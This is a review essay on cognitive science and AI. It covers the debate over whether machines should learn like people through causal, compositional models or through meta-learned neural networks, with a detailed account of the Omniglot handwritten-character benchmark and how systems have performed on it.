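Since 2017 psychologists have built a research programme on this mechanism. Binz and colleagues argue that a meta-learned model can explain any behaviour that a Bayesian model can, because training can approximate Bayes' rule. It can also be used where a Bayesian model is hard to specify. One Bayesian model of how people learn mathematical relationships assumed that people expect 98.8% of them to be linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% some other non-linear kind. The assumption worked well, but nobody knows the real frequencies. A meta-learned model can be trained without them, as long as it has realistic examples.

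Researchers can also imitate the limits of human thought by using a smaller network. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that a network with a single hidden unit neglected base rates, as people often do. For example, someone who neglects base rates would be just as sure that a digit with a cross-bar is a seven even if ones were far more common than sevens.

The brain may work in a similar way. In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, and that the resulting network then learns much faster through its activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes supporting evidence from Ryoma Hattori and colleagues, who studied mice in a task where the rewarded choice keeps changing. In part of the prefrontal cortex, learning across sessions depended on changes in connections, while learning within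 a session depended on ongoing activity.

Some comparisons do not favour the theory. Sreejan Kumar and colleagues gave people and meta-learning agents tasks that followed simple abstract rules, along with versions that had similar statistics but no such rules. People did better on the rule-based tasks, while the agents did worse on them, even when they had trained only on rule-based tasks. The agents' biases became more human-like when the researchers also trained them to reproduce people's verbal descriptions of the tasks.

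Recent work has made the practice more realistic. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate many everyday learning and decision problems, and trained networks on them. The networks predicted people's choices trial by trial in 15 experiments better than several established cognitive models. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on thousands of tasks that link images to high-level concepts, with no data on human behaviour. Its representations predicted people's similarity judgements and activity in high-level visual cortex better than those of the pre-trained networks it started from. The improvement in predicting behaviour depended on which concepts the tasks covered, while the improvement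 in predicting brain activity came mainly from training the network to learn new tasks quickly.

The case for implicit models now has better evidence than learning curves. Abigail Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, meta-learned a set of starting weights for producing alternating sequences, such as "5 42 5 42". They then adapted copies of the network to particular number pairs and treated each copy's weights as one long list. Adding the weights for (1, 5) to those for (2, 6) and subtracting those for (2, 5) produced a network that worked for (1, 6) without having trained on that pair. This was much more reliable with meta-learned starting weights than with random or conventionally pre-trained ones. The weights behaved as if they had separate slots for the two numbers, although nobody had built these in. However, each task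 was a combination of two parts, so the network had a clear structure to discover.

Most of this research does little to explain how people came to learn as they do. Binz and colleagues mainly use fully trained networks as models of adult behaviour, and leave open how much of the slow learning happened in evolution and how much in childhood.

### Lake and colleagues' reply

In their 2017 response, Lake and colleagues agreed that learning with little hand engineering is a valuable principle. Children learn without an engineer adjusting their representations. But evolution may have given children inborn mechanisms that amount to "highly engineered" representations or algorithms. An engineer who wants a machine to learn like a person might reasonably copy these mechanisms, while one who wants general AI might not.

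Lake and colleagues preferred to explore structure and learning together, first finding out which ingredients are useful, building them in if necessary, and then asking how a system could learn them. In 2008, for example, Charles Kemp and Tenenbaum used an explicit grammar to discover whether a dataset is best organised as a tree, a ring or some other form. Lake and others later found a way to learn some of the same forms implicitly. A researcher who considers only models with minimal assumptions might never find out that such forms are useful. Lake and colleagues added that DeepMind's own AlphaGo contained many hand-chosen features of Go, so a few well-supported ingredients from psychology should be acceptable too.

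They also pointed out that DeepMind's systems for characters and Atari games, which started with less structure than Lake and colleagues recommended, did not approach the speed and flexibility of human learning. This was a fair summary in 2017, but language models now converse well after learning mostly from text. Botvinick and colleagues had given conversation as an example of a domain too complex to model by hand. Irie and Lake suggest that ordinary text also gives these networks practice in learning from a few examples. A passage often introduces a new idea and then uses it again, so a network that learns the idea from the first mention will predict the later ones better.

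Lake and colleagues replied to the charge that their models are too explicit by saying that a causal model need not be open to introspection. They did not insist on symbols either, so they disagree little with Çağlar and Hanson about what form a model must take. The question is whether a network's implicit model can be used for the same range of tasks, such as explaining, imagining and planning.

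### What remains in dispute

The two sides have moved closer, as Botvinick and colleagues thought they might. In *Whither symbols*, Griffiths, Lake and three colleagues argue that networks now show much of the rapid learning and flexible combination that once seemed to require symbols in the mind. But they add that networks do this only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Someone who favours learning can reply that children also grow up surrounded by language. It is still unclear how much of the networks' success comes from the learning method and how much from the structure that people have already put into the data.

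Another disagreement is about what happens when assumptions change. If the biologist learns that insects grow larger in wet years, a Bayesian modeller can add rainfall to the model and recalculate. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-learned network that has never practised on such species usually has to train again. *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition* (Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a reply to them co-written by Joshua Tenenbaum, compares the flexibility of the two approaches and recommends combining them. A network that practises on a wide enough range of changes might not need retraining, but nobody can list in advance every change that a person could handle.

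Hansen and colleagues' objection to compositional representations is also separate from the question of learning. A network might learn such representations, as Tenenbaum and McCoy's results suggest on a small scale. That would support the PDP view of where structure comes from but count against the view that a learner is better off without compositional structure.

The dispute over innateness is partly about timescale. Evolution can be seen as the slow outer loop of meta-learning. A newborn's brain then resembles a network with well-chosen starting weights, and its start-up software is both innate and the product of a long search. Lake and colleagues could accept this account. In 2017 they predicted that gradient descent would probably not achieve what that search did, and meta-learning studies have tested this prediction mainly for compositionality.

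## The case that human models are partial, relational or social

Several of the 2017 commentators accepted that people reason with mental models, but thought that Lake and colleagues had described these models as too causal, too complete or too solitary.

### Recognition and constraints

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist, both at New York University, agreed with the article's main argument but wanted a broader notion of a model. BPL recognises a character by reconstructing how someone drew it. Davis and Marcus doubted that much recognition works this way. Someone who knows cats can recognise one in a cartoon, a painting, a marble sculpture or a cloud, while knowing little about how sculptures are made or how clouds form. Children easily tell cats from dogs, though even biologists only partly understand how the two animals develop differently. Children also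 recognise letters well before they can write them, so even recognising characters, the task BPL performs, may not need a model of handwriting. Davis and Marcus allowed that Chinese may be different, because drawing the characters is a good way to memorise them.

Lake and colleagues replied with the example of a fridge. Pattern recognition may be enough to identify one, but a person who has never seen a fridge can still represent it as a heavy, rigid, inanimate thing and plan how to move it. By the same reasoning, people recognise the marble cat by its looks and use a model of objects to predict that it will stay on its plinth. This distinction is sensible, but it makes BPL a special case, because strokes are used both to recognise and to produce a character, and most categories have nothing that serves both purposes.

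Davis and Marcus also questioned the physics engine. Someone carrying small creatures in a closed steel box can predict that they will stay inside as long as the box stays closed, without knowing what they are, how they move, what shape the box is or where it is going. A simulation needs a value for each of these before it can start. It could guess the values at random and run many times, but it might still miss possible escapes. If creatures escaped in 3% of cases, 100 runs would show no escapes about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The prediction follows in one step from the constraint that solid things do not pass through solid walls.

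In other cases the engine is more accurate than people are. Davis and Marcus point out that the engine Battaglia and colleagues used in 2013 to model people's judgements about falling towers would easily handle both balance beams and gyroscopes. People often misjudge balance beams, and most find gyroscopes mystifying. A balance beam tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance from the pivot. If one side has three equal weights at distance 2 and the other has two at distance 4, the products are 6 and 8, so the beam tips towards the two weights. Someone who compares only the weights will pick the wrong side.

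Lake and colleagues answered that an intuitive theory can support predictions about a great variety of scenes while leaving out most of what a physicist would include. How coarse the mind's physics engine is, if it has one, is an empirical question. On intuitive psychology, Davis and Marcus had noted that an onlooker who sees someone dial a telephone can guess that a conversation is coming without knowing with whom or why. Lake and colleagues replied that a theory of agents can likewise be useful without specifying every step of someone's planning.

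That works for the telephone call but not for the box, because even a coarse simulation has to give the creatures a position. Coarseness also does not explain why an engine would handle towers but fail at balance beams, whose physics is simpler. Lake and colleagues can still predict what happens to the creatures, since their account of infants' knowledge includes the principle that solid objects do not pass through one another, but that prediction follows from the principle without the simulation.

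### Qualitative models and analogy

Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner of Northwestern University proposed a detailed alternative to the physics engine. In their example, people know that the higher the heat, the quicker water boils, but they don't know the equations of heat flow. A qualitative model records relationships of this kind and the direction of each change, without amounts. For the water in a bath, it might contain only this:

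direction of change in level = sign of (inflow − outflow).

If the tap is running and the plug is in, water flows in but not out, so the level rises whatever the size of the bath. If the plug is out, the level could rise, fall or stay the same, and a person can tell from the model that this depends on which flow is larger. A simulation would need numbers for both flows to predict anything.

Forbus and Gentner also consider analogy central to human thought. In Gentner's theory of structure mapping, a reasoner matches the relations in two situations, even if the objects look nothing alike, and uses the more familiar situation to fill in what is missing from the other. For example, someone who knows that water flows between two connected tanks until the levels match can predict what happens when a hot brick touches a cold one. If temperature corresponds to water level and heat to water, the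 bricks should end up equally warm.

Forbus and his collaborators built these ideas into a program called Companion. It learned a new game faster if it had already learned an analogous one. It also acquired causal models by reading text, and these models improved its play in a complex strategy game. Given a series of sketches of moving objects, it progressed from simple to complex ideas of force in the same order as children. Forbus and Gentner found it hard to see how simulation could explain this progression, or the meaning of a sentence such as "temperature depends on heat".

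Lake and colleagues did not respond to the Companion results. They said only that infants' core knowledge is not meant to capture people's later understanding of electricity, heat, light and sound, which may build on it with the help of language. This could explain why people, who are used to dividing the world into objects and agents, mistakenly picture electrons as tiny colliding balls and enzymes as trying to achieve something. The reply defends their account of start-up software, but that account leaves out much of what adults know about a kitchen or a workshop. Forbus and Gentner had a more developed proposal for that knowledge.

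### Fragments and precedents

Nick Chater of the University of Warwick and Mike Oaksford of Birkbeck doubted that people's knowledge forms theories at all. They pointed to the "illusion of explanatory depth", which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People feel they understand how a crossbow works or how a fridge stays cold, but when pressed to explain, few can give more than sketchy, incoherent fragments. Their explanations of their own behaviour often seem just as improvised.

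Intuitions also contradict one another. Chater and Oaksford mention the common assumption that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, even in a vacuum. Galileo showed that this assumption contradicts itself by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more, so it should fall faster. No consistent theory gives both answers, but a person who reasons from remembered examples can easily give either, depending on which comes to mind.

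Chater and Oaksford therefore compare knowledge to case law. A judge decides a new case from its facts and its links to earlier decisions. Over time, these decisions form a tradition that is coherent in places, although no general theory implies them all. Chater and Oaksford see language as a similar tradition, in which people handle each new sentence by reference to past ones. They think either Bayesian models or neural networks could work like this.

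In reply, Lake and colleagues argued that even a shallow understanding of a fridge is probably a causal model, though an incomplete one. They also argued that the legal comparison supports their view. Whether a precedent applies depends on the nature of the offence and the circumstances, not on the plaintiff's surname. Likewise, two letters are similar because similar strokes produced them, regardless of how closely their pixels match. On this view, people match a new situation to old ones by causal structure. Lake and colleagues added that people may invent some small theories on the spot, which would explain why those theories are vague and sometimes conflict.

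The point about precedents is good, though Lake and colleagues offer it as a likely account, not a finding. They also concede a lot by making it, because if people improvise theories that contradict one another, most of their lasting knowledge could be the stock of fragments that Chater and Oaksford describe. Intuitive physics and psychology would then be the main candidates for anything more coherent. Matching cases by causal structure is also very close to what Forbus and Gentner call analogy.

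### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Marcus has used related arguments in a much wider criticism of deep learning. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he described the technique as one tool among many, and in 2020 he called for hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun summarise his proposal as a hand-coded module for manipulating symbols on top of a network that recognises patterns. They disagree because they think both people and machines can learn to use symbols.

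The steel box example helps explain the appeal of a hybrid. A symbolic rule with variables can directly express the principle that whatever is in a closed container stays there, for any container and any contents. A network that has learned from many particular boxes may or may not generalize to a new one.

Marcus has often cited the strange mistakes of language models as evidence that they lack a model of the world. *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* objects that people's own world models are messy patterns of thought that at best approximate a neat formal model. Chater and Oaksford's examples and the gyroscope example in Marcus's own commentary support this objection. A mistake may show that a model is incomplete without showing that there is no model.

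In 2025 Marcus kept arguing for built-in knowledge. In a September *New York Times* essay, he called for proper world models, core knowledge instead of learning from scratch, and different tools for different problems, according to Simanaitis's *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (2025). In December, he argued in Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) that humans should program some of the world's rules into AI systems. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and call hybrids the most promising route to robust reasoning.

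Marcus's assessment of the leading systems has changed somewhat. In August 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 still had the problems with chess and world models that he had described before. A year later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the newer system builds symbolic world models. He was responding to results on the ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a different software set-up, and kept compact notes on its environment, including the lengths of mechanisms and what each control did. In 2017 Forbus and Gentner wrote that networks had difficulty with even one or two relations, which is clearly no longer true.

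GPT-6 Astra's success supports Marcus's view that explicit models are useful, but it does not show that humans have to program them in, since the system may have learned to write them itself. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, and he considers the robustness of its models the key open question. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he also says that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for example in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. If a network that writes and runs code counts as a hybrid, the remaining dispute is mostly about where its symbols come from.

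In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gives much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean, a symbolic system for checking proofs. He doubts that the success will carry over to fields where answers are harder to verify. Lean differs from the models in the 2017 debate in that it can check every step of an argument but has no built-in knowledge of cats, boxes or people.

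### Learning from other people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and his colleague Enoch Lambert, of Tufts University, pointed out that many animals also have something like intuitive physics and psychology. Apes can tell when a branch is too weak to hold them, and birds build nests without having seen one built. Experiments suggest that children differ from chimpanzees mainly in social knowledge. Children imitate others and learn readily from teachers, which lets people build up shared information. Dennett and Lambert left open whether this depends on better models of other minds, new kinds of model or a greater ability to acquire models.

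Jennifer Clegg and Kathleen Corriveau of Boston University argued that culture soon begins to alter the start-up software. Children in the United States, China and Iran all get better at understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, but at widely different ages. Preschoolers in communities that expect children to learn by watching are better at learning this way than children from Western, industrialised societies.

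Michael Henry Tessler, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank of Stanford University tested how much instructions help people play the video game Frostbite. They gave half of 20 people a written description of how the game works, then had all 20 play for five minutes. Those who read the description scored 2,440 points on average, compared with 1,333 for the others. The best score with instructions was 7,720, after two minutes, and the best without them was 3,530, after about four. The difference is large, though the groups were small. Language can also teach what is hard to observe or dangerous to learn firsthand, such as which plants are poisonous.

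Tessler and colleagues add that the social setting makes a small amount of data more informative. Suppose a toy is equally likely to have one function or two, and a teacher who knew of a second would demonstrate it nine times in ten. If the teacher demonstrates only one, the probability that the toy has only one function rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If someone instead finds the first function by accident, and would have a 50% chance of missing any other, the probability is only 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. Children do tend to treat a complex toy as having a single function if that is all a teacher shows them.

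Lake and colleagues agreed that social and cultural learning is essential and admitted that their article had largely left it out. They had concentrated on ingredients that engineers might implement within a few years. But they thought social learning builds on the start-up software. The toy example fits this view, because the child has to treat the teacher as someone with knowledge and a purpose. They regarded cultural differences as variations on a common core. A modern architect and a medieval peasant might give different reasons for the same action, but both would refer to somebody's desires and reasoning. Clegg and Corriveau's evidence about false beliefs is compatible with this, since the children differ only in when they improve.

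This reply does not settle which ingredient researchers should have studied first. Lake and colleagues expected that understanding the early building blocks would make language easier to explain. AI developed in a different order, and language models acquired most of their abilities from text people had written. Tessler and colleagues had urged AI researchers to make learning from others a high priority, and the later history supports their view in this respect.

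Social learning also means that less of a person's knowledge has to be causal. Someone can avoid a plant because a neighbour called it poisonous without having a model of what the poison does, and the neighbour may not have one either.

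## Learning a new handwritten character from one example

Davis and Marcus doubted that people need to know how a thing comes about to recognise it. Handwritten characters are a good test of this because the way people write them is simple enough to record and model. If learning a character from one example requires a causal, compositional model, a system without such a model should fail or need far more training on other characters.

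### Omniglot and its five tasks

The older MNIST benchmark has 6,000 training images of each digit, so a program can do well just by finding the images closest to a new digit and copying their label. Lake and colleagues put this method's error rate at about 5%. People can often recognise an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, introduced Omniglot, a dataset with the opposite proportions. It has 1,623 characters but only 20 drawings of each. The characters come from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean and a script invented for the television series *Futurama*. People recruited online copied the printed characters with a mouse or trackpad, and the dataset includes the recorded strokes for every image. Thirty of the alphabets, with 964 characters, form a background set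 from which a system can learn what characters are like in general. The test characters come from the other 20 alphabets, and the system sees only images of these.

The Characters Challenge is to learn as much from one image of a new character as people do. With Omniglot, it consists of five tasks:

1. Classify: find another person's drawing of the character among 20 characters from the same alphabet.
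2. Generate: draw new examples of the character.
3. Parse: divide the character into strokes, in a plausible order.
4. Invent a new character that would fit a given alphabet, after seeing ten of its characters.
5. Invent a new character with no alphabet to follow.

One system has to do all five. People don't need a separate course of training for each.

### How BPL represents a character

BPL, which the three researchers published with the dataset, builds up its program for drawing a character in levels:

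1. A primitive is a short pen movement, such as a small hook. BPL has a library of 1,250 primitives, which it learned by grouping about 55,000 movements from the background recordings.
2. A sub-part is a primitive with a particular shape and size. Brief pauses of the pen separate one sub-part from the next.
3. A part is a whole stroke, from putting the pen down to lifting it.
4. A relation determines where a stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the other strokes.
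5. A character type is a set of strokes and relations, such as the program for a capital T.
6. A token is one occasion of drawing that type, with its own small variations in shape, size and position.
7. An image is the ink that the token leaves on a grid of 105 by 105 pixels.

To produce a T, for example, BPL might generate a program that draws a horizontal stroke and then a vertical one that begins along the first. Running this program twice gives two slightly different Ts, perhaps one with a sloping bar and another with an off-centre stem.

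Each level depends only on the ones above it, so the probability of everything together is a product. For a character type ψ, tokens θ₁ to θ_M and their images I₁ to I_M,

P(ψ, θ₁, …, θ_M, I₁, …, I_M) = P(ψ) · ∏ₘ P(θₘ | ψ) · P(Iₘ | θₘ).

The first factor is how plausible the program is as a character. The others are how probable each token is given the program, and each image given its token. The first factor is itself a product,

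P(ψ) = P(κ) · ∏ᵢ P(Sᵢ) · P(Rᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁),

where κ is the number of strokes, Sᵢ is the i-th stroke and Rᵢ its relation to the strokes before it. Programs made of common movements in common arrangements therefore have a higher prior probability than programs made of rare ones. In the background set, Lake and colleagues estimated that about half of all strokes begin along an earlier stroke, a third begin independently, and the rest begin at an earlier stroke's start or end.

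### How BPL finds a program and classifies an image

Given an image, BPL has to work backwards to the program. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so the search starts from the ink:

1. Thin the ink to lines one pixel wide, and mark the places where lines end or fork.
2. Send an imaginary pen on random walks along the lines until it has covered all of them. Repeat this to collect up to 150 candidate ways of drawing the character.
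3. Divide the strokes of each candidate into sub-parts, match these to primitives, and score the result.
4. Keep the best few candidates, adjust their curves to fit the original image, and try other stroke orders, directions and relations.

The random walk favors moves that keep the pen going straight. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(−λ · angle), where the angle is how sharply the pen turns and λ sets how strongly the walk favors smaller angles. Lifting the pen counts as a 45-degree turn, and retracing a line counts as a 90-degree turn. If λ is 0.05 per degree, going straight is about 9.5 times as probable as lifting the pen.

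The model then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the remaining programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds only two programs for an image. A two-stroke program has a prior probability of 0.02 and would produce the image with probability 0.5. A three-stroke program fits the ink a little better, with a likelihood of 0.6, but its prior is only 0.001. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.01 and 0.0006. The two-stroke program therefore gets 0.01/0.0106, or about 94%, of the posterior probability, because its 20 times higher prior outweighs its slightly worse fit.

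To classify a test image, BPL takes the five best programs for each of the 20 examples and checks how well they can redraw the test image. It may vary the details of the token, such as the exact curve of a stroke, but not the strokes and relations themselves. The score for an example is approximately

P(test image | example) ≈ Σₖ wₖ · max_θ P(test image | θ) · P(θ | ψₖ),

where wₖ is the weight of the k-th program. In the toy case the weights are 0.94 and 0.06. If the two programs could redraw the test image with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, the score would be 0.94 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.05, or about 0.19. An example of some other character might score 0.01, and BPL would choose the first. (The real probabilities are minute, so the program works with their logarithms.) BPL also does the comparison in reverse, by fitting programs for the test image to the example. With a perfect search this second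 step would add nothing, but with an approximate one it improved the results in pilot tests.

### What the designers built in

BPL's designers supplied the form of these programs. Characters consist of strokes and sub-strokes, each sub-stroke is a smooth curve with five control points, and there are four kinds of relation. The designers also specified how ink spreads from the pen and designed the search. BPL learned the rest from the background set: the primitives and which tend to follow which, the usual numbers and positions of strokes, how common each relation is, and how much two drawings of the same character differ. Lake and colleagues describe the causal representations as "prewired", though they suggest that a deeper form of learning-to-learn might construct them.

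BPL learned from pen recordings as well as images, while the neural networks in the 2015 study trained only on images. This difference matters when comparing them, as does a correction BPL needed before it could invent convincing characters. BPL generated strokes largely independently, except for where they began, so the strokes sometimes overlapped in ways that real ones rarely do. Its designers measured the overlap in real characters and selected BPL's inventions to match.

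BPL leaves out some of what people notice. It does not explicitly represent symmetry or parallel lines, and it cannot combine several examples to learn that a feature such as the cross-bar of a 7 is optional.

### Error rates in classification

The classification test used ten alphabets that were not in the background set, with 40 trials for each. In each trial, one person had drawn the test image and another the 20 examples. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people, who each did one trial per alphabet, had an error rate of 4.5%, and BPL had one of 3.3%. The gap is about five answers in 400, and the people answered quickly with no reward for accuracy, so it is not evidence that BPL is the better learner. A convolutional network that had learned to distinguish the 964 background characters had an error rate of 13.5%. A Siamese network, which trains on pairs of images to judge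 whether they show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0% after extra training on distorted copies of the background images.

The researchers also disabled parts of BPL to see which mattered. One version had to draw each character as a single continuous curve, so it could not combine strokes. It still modelled the path of a pen, but it had an error rate of 14.0%, no better than the convolutional network. Another version assumed that drawings of the same character vary three times as much as they do, and had an error rate of 11.0%.

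A third change made almost no difference. When the researchers removed BPL's learned preferences for particular shapes, sizes, positions and relations of strokes, the error rate was 3.5%. They concluded that a more general ability to find parts in an image "may suffice for classification", without knowledge of which strokes are common in the world's alphabets.

None of these versions removed causality while keeping the parts, for instance by describing a character as an arrangement of shapes without modeling how a person draws them. The evidence that causality helps with classification therefore comes from comparing BPL with neural networks, which differed from it in many other ways.

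### The visual Turing tests

The other four tasks have no single right answer, so Lake and colleagues asked people to judge the results. In each "visual Turing test", judges compared drawings by people with drawings by a program and said which were the program's. Judges who cannot tell the difference are right 50% of the time.

In the test of new examples, judges compared nine drawings of an unfamiliar character by people with nine of the same character by BPL. They identified BPL's set 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. Judges identified the machine's set 65% of the time when it came from a version of BPL that drew single curves, and 80% when it came from a version that allowed too much variation. In the parsing test, judges watched pairs of short films showing a person and BPL drawing the same character stroke by stroke. They picked out BPL's film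 59% of the time, and 71% when the researchers randomised the order and direction of its strokes. This result bears on causality because the finished drawings were the same and only the process differed.

Judges did no better than chance, at 49%, at identifying characters that BPL had invented for a given alphabet. They were also right 49% of the time in a control condition, where the researchers assigned BPL's inventions to the wrong alphabets. Judges disagreed about whether the program would match an alphabet's style too closely or not closely enough. The test therefore shows that the inventions looked like plausible letters, but not that they suited their alphabets. In a separate experiment on classifying alphabets, BPL captured style about as well as people. When BPL invented characters freely, judges were right 51% of the time if it could reuse strokes from earlier characters, and 57%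 if it could not.

The researchers removed irrelevant clues by redrawing the work of people and programs in the same digital ink and, in the first test, matching the sizes of the drawings. In the two tests of invention, they gave people only three seconds to draw each character, because elaborate designs would have revealed that a person had drawn them. BPL therefore succeeded at imitating quick, simple drawings made with a mouse.

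### Training on five alphabets

Thirty alphabets are far more than most people know, so the researchers retrained BPL and the convolutional network twice, each time on a different set of five that included Latin and Greek. BPL's error rate rose only slightly, to 4.3% with the first set and 4.0% with the second, close to the 4.5% for people. The network's error rate rose to 24.0% and 22.3%. BPL's new examples were still hard to tell from people's, with judges right 52% of the time for one set and 57% for the other.

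This is the study's best evidence that built-in structure can replace experience. A network that has to learn what a stroke is needs many characters, while BPL only has to learn which strokes are common. How much experience a model should have for a fair comparison with people is a separate question, since adults have also spent years looking at objects and drawing them.

### Progress in classification since 2015

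Classification soon became a popular test of meta-learning. One successful method was the prototypical network, which turns each image into a point in an abstract space and labels a test image by the nearest example. During training, it learns to place drawings of the same character close together. By 2017 its error rate had fallen to 4.0%, which appeared to match human performance.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report three years after the dataset's release, pointed out that the task had become easier. Most researchers now drew the candidates from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. They also used more background characters and quadrupled the number by rotating each one by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counting the results as new characters. Lake and colleagues retrained the prototypical network on the original, harder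 task, in which all the candidates come from one alphabet. Its error rate was 13.7%, compared with 4.5% for people. The table gives error rates for this original task.

| System | 30 alphabets | Five alphabets | 30 alphabets plus altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL (2015) | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Siamese network (2015) | – | – | 8.0% |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
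| Recursive cortical network (2017) | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator (2017) | – | – | 1.5% |
| Generative neuro-symbolic model (2020) | 5.7% | – | – |

The attentive recurrent comparator made fewer errors than people did, even on the harder task. This network alternates between two images and estimates how similar they are. It has no model of how people draw characters and cannot draw one itself. A learner can therefore match people at recognising a character from one example without a causal model of handwriting. But the network needed the rotated characters, as well as copies that the researchers had stretched, sheared and shifted. Some of these alterations may substitute for abilities that people's visual systems already have. The rotated characters are harder to justify, because they give the network four times as many characters to learn from.

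The easier forms of the task are now close to solved. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a harder replacement for Omniglot because recent methods had "achieved almost perfect performances". Researchers still use the easier forms. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026), for example, pools all 50 alphabets and trains on 1,298 characters, so a network may already have trained on other letters from a test character's alphabet. Such results are not directly comparable with the 2015 figures for people and BPL.

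### Progress in drawing and parsing

Networks made slower progress on the creative tasks. Rezende and colleagues' 2016 network, which builds an image in steps while attending to one region at a time, could draw further examples of a new character from a single image. Lake and colleagues found some of these examples compelling, but others varied too much to look like the same character. When the network invented letters for a given alphabet, the results were often blurry. Lake and colleagues doubted that any such network would pass a visual Turing test, though nobody had run one. They also found that nobody had tried any new system on all five tasks.

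One response, Feinman and Lake's (2020) *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept the structure of BPL's program but used neural networks within it. The system draws on a simulated canvas. One network takes the canvas as input and sets where the next stroke begins, another sets its path, and a third determines whether the character is finished. Each stroke can therefore depend on all the earlier ones, whereas BPL's strokes are largely independent. The system learns from the pen recordings how strokes usually meet, without a list of relations. Its designers still supplied the division into strokes, the type of curve, and the procedure that turns strokes into ink.

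This one system classifies characters, parses them, draws new examples and invents new characters freely. Feinman and Lake left the fifth task, inventing a letter for a given alphabet, to future work. The system's classification error rate is 5.7%, close to BPL's 3.3%, and less of it was designed by hand. Its freely invented characters look more like real ones than BPL's do, but the strokes in its new examples sometimes join sloppily, which BPL's fixed relations would have prevented. The evidence on the creative tasks is weaker than BPL's because it consists mostly of sample drawings, without human judges. Feinman and Lake also surveyed nine systems other than BPL, none of which had attempted more than three of the five tasks.

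*Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020), an earlier study by the same two researchers, isolates the value of compositionality better than the original comparison did. It compares three neural generators of characters that differ in how much structure their designers built in. The generator with the strongest compositional structure generalised best to new characters.

Diffusion models challenge this line of work because they draw well without building drawings from strokes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can start from pure noise and, guided by one example, turn it step by step into a new drawing. In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) trained 1,320 models of several types on Omniglot. They used other neural networks to score how recognisable each model's drawings were and how much they varied. Diffusion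 models came closest to people on the two measures combined. A network of Rezende's type, at a similar size, produced drawings that the scoring network recognised 74% of the time on Omniglot and only 61% of the time on a second dataset of everyday doodles, such as clocks.

When the researchers compared individual doodles, they still found a gap between people and the diffusion models. People could depart further from the example and still produce something recognisable, and they relied on fewer and more local features. A later study, *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), varied the strength of constraints on a network's internal code for images. For most types of constraint, tightening it at first made the sketches more recognisable and less original, and beyond a certain point did the reverse. The right inductive bias can thus bring a network's drawings closer to people's without a built-in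 model of pen strokes.

These results weaken the claim that one-shot drawing needs a causal model, but the test was easier than the original. The models trained on characters from all 50 alphabets, with only three characters per alphabet held back, whereas BPL was tested on alphabets that were not in its training data. A diffusion model of this kind also does not identify the order of the strokes, so it does not do the parsing task.

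Boutin and colleagues fairly criticize Omniglot because the people who drew its characters were told to copy printed ones as accurately as they could, so the drawings probably vary less than those people would make freely. This affects what any system, including BPL, learns from the dataset. It affects the first visual Turing test less, because the researchers asked people in that test to draw a new example.

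### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems based on large language models can do versions of several tasks, though usually one at a time. *Classifying the Unknown* (2025) presents Rosetta, a network that classifies symbols from unfamiliar scripts after seeing a few examples in its input, without retraining. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025) describes a model that converts the image of a character into a program made of smooth curves. The model was trained only on modern Chinese characters but could also reconstruct characters in Oracle Bone Script, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and it did much better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is close to parsing, although reproducing a shape is easier than recovering how someone wrote it. *HandwritingAgent* (2026) describes a language model that plans letters and writes them as editable lines in the style of a handwriting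 sample. Like BPL, the last two systems represent writing as something like a program, but they use a general-purpose model to produce that program.

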